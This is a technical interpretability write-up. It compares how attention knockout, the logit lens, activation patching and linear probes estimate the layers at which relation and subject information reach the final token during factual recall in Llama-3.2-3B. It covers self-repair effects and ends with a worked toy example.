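Llama-3.2-3B is one of the four models in Agarwal's patching study, and Lu and colleagues examined the same model with attention knockout and the logit lens. The three measurements roughly agree on when the answer emerges at the final token, but their estimates of when relation information arrives there differ by up to ten of the model's 28 layers. Some of this disagreement may come from the prompts, but much of it probably comes from the methods, because each detects a different effect of the same information.

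### The knockout and logit lens results

Lu and colleagues wanted to explain why a model that knows a fact in English often gets it wrong in another language. They collected 477 facts and wrote each one in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish, which gave 2,862 prompts. The facts cover ten relation types, including currencies, religions, musical instruments and the colours of objects. All the timing results come from Llama-3.2-3B. They used a second model, Qwen2.5-3B, only to test whether their methods for improving recall also worked on another model.

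For the knockouts, they hand-marked the words that express the relation. In "The main religion practiced in United States is", these are "religion" and "practiced", whereas Geva and colleagues would also have counted "The", "main" and "in". The narrower choice keeps the first token out of the relation group, so the first-position effect is an unlikely cause of the relation result. It also leaves more routes for relation information to reach the final token, which can still attend to "in", whose state may contain information from "religion" and "practiced".

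They blocked the final token's attention in windows of six layers, about a fifth of the network. Blocking attention to either the subject or the relation hurt predictions in layers 10 to 20, and the pattern was very similar in English and the other languages. Because they give a single range for both, this result does not show which information reaches the final token first.

At layer 16, the logit lens's top-ranked token at the final position was the English relation word or a close equivalent for 43.30% of the English prompts and 32.65% of the others. The share of prompts whose top token changed to the correct English answer rose from layer 15 and peaked at layer 21.

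| Method | Relation | Subject or answer | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention knockout | Layers 10–20 | Subject: layers 10–20 | Ten relation types in six languages |
| Logit lens | Around layer 16 | Answer: from layer 15, peak at layer 21 | The same |
| Patching (Agarwal's onsets) | From layer 6, or layer 14 at the 50% threshold | Answer: from layer 18 | Eight English templates |

Agarwal's prompt templates all put the relation first and end in "is", and five of the eight are about words rather than the world. Lu and colleagues' English templates vary more; examples include "Banana has a color of" and "The primary instrument played by Ludwig van Beethoven is the". Only one relation, a country's official language, appears in both studies, with almost the same wording. Lu and colleagues also seem to number the layers from 0, so some of their figures may be offset from Agarwal's by one layer.

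### Why the relation word ranks first so late

The logit lens gives the latest estimate for the relation, partly because of how the count works. A relation word counts only if it outranks every other token in the vocabulary, and in the early layers its rivals are mostly very common words. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, showed this with the tuned lens, which applies a learned correction to each layer's state before the output projection:

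$$\mathrm{TunedLens}(x^{\ell}) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_{\ell}\,x^{\ell} + b_{\ell})$$

In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens at the first layer were among the ten most frequent tokens in English Wikipedia, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. By the final layer, the model had replaced almost 80% of those early predictions. Llama 3 8B showed a similar trend. The final token of a prompt about Thailand's religion could therefore contain a usable signal for "religion" at layer 6 while "the" still ranked first.

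The tuned lens's learned correction is meant to make lower layers more reliable to read, and Lu and colleagues also doubt the plain logit lens there. The tuned lens might not help much with relation words, though, because it is trained to reproduce the model's final prediction from each layer's state. That prediction is the answer, so the correction could favour possible answers over a word like "religion".

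In the later layers, the answer is the main token that outranks the relation word. Only one token can rank first, so "religion" drops from first place as soon as "Buddhism" ranks first, even if the state still contains the relation. This also makes it almost inevitable that the relation word comes before the answer, because the answer must rank first at the top layer when the model answers an English prompt correctly. A relation word that ranks first at any point will therefore usually do so in a lower layer.

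The layer at which the answer appears also depends on whether it must rank first. On Japanese prompts that the model answered correctly, the correct English answer began to rise in the ranking at about layer 10, well before it ranked first.

Another result from the same study suggests that the model may use the relation before the logit lens can show it. When Lu and colleagues projected each attention update onto the vocabulary, they found that layer 15 was especially important for extracting answers from English prompts. If attention in that layer selects Thailand's religion and not its currency, the relation already has an effect one layer before the 43.30% reported at layer 16. But these results are averages, and the early answers may come from different prompts than the relation words at layer 16. Also, on the additive account of recall, extraction would not need the relation yet.

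The percentages also depend on which words count as equivalents. Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o score candidate words for similarity to the relation word and accepted those above 0.8, such as "hue" for "color". The scoring guide put instances such as "red" below 0.5, so that possible answers wouldn't count. Before GPT-4o scored them, candidates had to pass a similarity check in WordNet, a database of English words, so the Japanese word for "religion" would probably not have counted. Part of the difference between 43.30% and 32.65% may therefore come from prompts where the model represented the relation in the prompt's language.

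### Five worked examples in the prompt

Lu and colleagues also tried prompts with five worked examples before the question. Their English example asks "What is the main religion in each country?", lists five countries with their religions, and ends with South Korea and a blank for the answer. In the non-English languages, the worked examples made both the relation word and the English answer rank first considerably more often, bringing the rates closer to those for English. They don't mention a change in the depth at which this happened.

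Besides containing extra examples, the prompt differs from an ordinary one in how it conveys the relation. In the illustration, the question names the relation once, far from the end, and every example then demonstrates it. Information about the relation can therefore also reach the final token from the answer labels of the earlier examples, which "The main religion practiced in United States is" does not have. This may partly explain the higher rate.

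To get a similar benefit without examples, the researchers averaged the final token's state over five-example prompts from all ten relations, then added twice this average to the model's layer 3 state on ordinary prompts. On non-English test prompts, the share with a correct English answer in the intermediate layers rose from 29% to 52%, and final accuracy rose from 20% to 39%. An average over ten relations cannot identify which one a prompt is about, so the model must still have taken that from the prompt's own words.

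The added vector made the relation word rank first even more often than the five examples did, but the examples gave better final accuracy, so a more readable relation evidently does not guarantee more correct answers. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the examples also show the model which language to answer in, which helps after the model has found the fact.

### How a knockout can blur or miss the relation stage

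The knockout range of layers 10 to 20 is compatible with two separate stages. Suppose the relation reaches the final token only in layer 13 and the subject only in layer 18, and a six-layer window centred on layer $\ell$ covers layers $\ell-2$ to $\ell+3$. The window then contains layer 13 when $\ell$ is from 10 to 15, and layer 18 when $\ell$ is from 15 to 20. Together the two drops would cover exactly layers 10 to 20, even though the stages are five layers apart.

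A knockout can also miss an early arrival that a patch detects. If the final token receives relation information over many layers, blocking layers 1 to 6 may do little harm because the token can still receive that information in layers 7 to 12. Blocking a later window may do more harm because fewer layers remain. Relation words can stay useful across many layers, as EuroLLM's late second peak also suggests, so blocking them may not do the most harm at the layers where their information first arrives.

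### Self-repair

Even when a knockout removes something useful, later components may compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this self-repair during factual recall in a 32-layer model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 CounterFact prompts. At the final token, they replaced one layer's attention update with updates from other prompts. They then compared each later layer's direct contribution to the answer's score with its direct contribution in a normal run.

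In one example, replacing the attention update in layer 18 made the attention update in layer 20 contribute much more than usual. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two reactions together restored about 70% of the lost score.

Repair on this scale can make an important edge look minor. Suppose a knockout lowers the score of an answer by 2 points, and the answer's probability was 0.50. If no other score changes, the probability falls to 0.12, a loss of 76%. If later layers restore 70% of the lost score, the net loss is 0.6 points and the probability falls only to 0.35, a loss of about 30%.

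If layer 20 would compensate when only layer 18 is blocked, a six-layer window has an advantage over a narrower one because it can block the relevant edges in both layers.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair for single attention heads as well, on ordinary text and across several model families and sizes. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the correct token's score rose after they replaced the output of a head that had supported it.

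Perhaps 30% of the repair came from the normalisation step before the output projection, which divides the final state by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. Replacing a helpful head's output usually shortens the state, so the factor falls to $S'$ and all the remaining contributions grow. If the correct token's original score is $z$ and the head's direct contribution changes by $\Delta D$, the score changes by

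$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) z + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D$$

With $z = 15$, $\Delta D = -0.5$ and a ratio $S/S'$ of only 1.02, the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no later component has reacted to the loss. The Llama models use a variant of the same normalisation, and Rushing and Nanda say the argument applies equally to it.

Both studies measured repair of a token's score. The relation may contribute little to that score directly and matter mainly because later layers use it. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether later layers also replace this kind of information when it is missing. If later layers replace a lost relation more easily than a lost subject, knockouts will understate how much the model normally relies on the relation edges. The sizes of the two drops in Llama-3.2-3B are therefore a poor guide to how much each kind of information matters in a normal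 run.

### Needed, sufficient and decodable

Knockouts and patches can give different depths even when both work perfectly, because a knockout tests whether an edge is necessary and a patch tests whether a state is sufficient. Geva and colleagues draw a related distinction between knockouts, which test where critical information moves, and causal tracing, which restores states to test where that information is located.

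The effect of a patch also depends on which token is patched. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) compared two positions in Llama 3.1 8B. Below a certain layer, replacing the states of the instruction's keyword changed the answer, while replacing the final token's state had almost no effect. Above that layer, keyword patches stopped working and final-token patches began to work, though never as often as the keyword patches had. Similar patches at the word "capital" would show up to which layer a model depends on the relation word itself. That layer could differ from the one where patching the final token can change which relation the model retrieves.

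A classifier can decode a relation from a model's activations even if those activations are neither necessary nor sufficient for recalling the fact. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber recorded what each attention head added to the final token just before the model named the second entity in a sentence. They trained a linear classifier on these contributions, using five examples of each of five relations. For the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-3B, the classifier identified the relation in new sentences with 91.06% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing.

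This is more than twice the 43.30% that Lu and colleagues found with the logit lens, but the two tasks are very different. The classifier had only five options and could combine features from several layers, while the logit lens had to rank one word above all others in the vocabulary at a single layer. The classifier's success makes it plausible that the final token receives relation information that the logit lens misses, but it does not show how deep in the model this information arrives.

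It also does not show that the model uses the features the classifier relies on. Popovič and Färber trace each of the classifier's decisions back to heads and words, but they stress that the resulting scores explain the classifier, not the model's computation. To show that these features control the model's answer, an experimenter would have to change them and see whether the model answers a different question.

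With 16 relations and Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 99% for "constellation" but only 40% for "part of". Popovič and Färber suggest that several relations between the same two entities may overlap in the model's state, which would make them hard for the classifier to separate even if the model could still output the right object.

Answers can also be decodable without determining the output. Llama-3.2-3B gave 1,877 wrong answers to Lu and colleagues' non-English prompts. In 407 of these cases, the correct English answer ranked first at layer 21, but the model did not give its equivalent in the prompt's language. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) also studies cases where models, including Llama-3.2-3B, give a wrong answer although the right one is decodable.

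Decoding and patching do sometimes agree. Gupta and colleagues inserted a state from a sentiment question into a multiple-choice question in Pythia-6.9B. When they patched lower layers, the model still answered with a letter from A to D, but when they patched higher layers, it answered "positive" or "negative". The change came at about the depth where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options at the top.

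### A constructed example

A toy model with 20 layers can show how the relation may control the output first even though the model needs the relation and subject edges in the same layer. The prompt is "The capital of France is", and three layers do all the work:

1. In layer 8, attention copies two units of the relation "capital" to the final token.
2. In layer 15, attention copies the country to the final token. It also brings the relation up to three units, taking whatever is missing from the prompt's relation word.
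3. In layer 18, the MLP produces the answer that fits the country and the relation with the most units. That answer has a probability of 0.60 if its relation has three units and 0.30 if it has two. Without a country, "Paris" has a probability of 0.05.

An experimenter blocks the final token's edges in one layer at a time. In a separate test, the experimenter inserts the final token's state from "The language of Japan is" after the same layer.

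| Intervention | Layer 8 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Block the relation | "Paris" stays at 0.60 | "Paris" falls to 0.30 |
| Block the subject | "Paris" stays at 0.60 | "Paris" falls to 0.05 |
| Insert the donor's state | The model answers "French" | The model answers "Japanese" |

Blocking the relation in layer 8 does not impair recall because layer 15 supplies all three units instead. Blocking it in layer 15 leaves only two units, and no later layer can add the third. The model needs both the relation edges and the subject edges only in layer 15. A six-layer window would give the same result because it cannot cover both layers 8 and 15.

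The state inserted after layer 8 contains two units of "language". Layer 15 then adds one unit of "capital" and copies "France" from the receiver's prompt. "Language" outweighs "capital" by two units to one, so the model answers "French". If the donor's state is instead inserted after layer 15, it already contains "Japan", so the model answers "Japanese". Patching therefore places the relation at layer 8 and the answer at layer 15, while knockout places both the relation and the subject at layer 15. If "capital" needs three units to outrank "the", the logit lens will not show the relation before layer 15 either.
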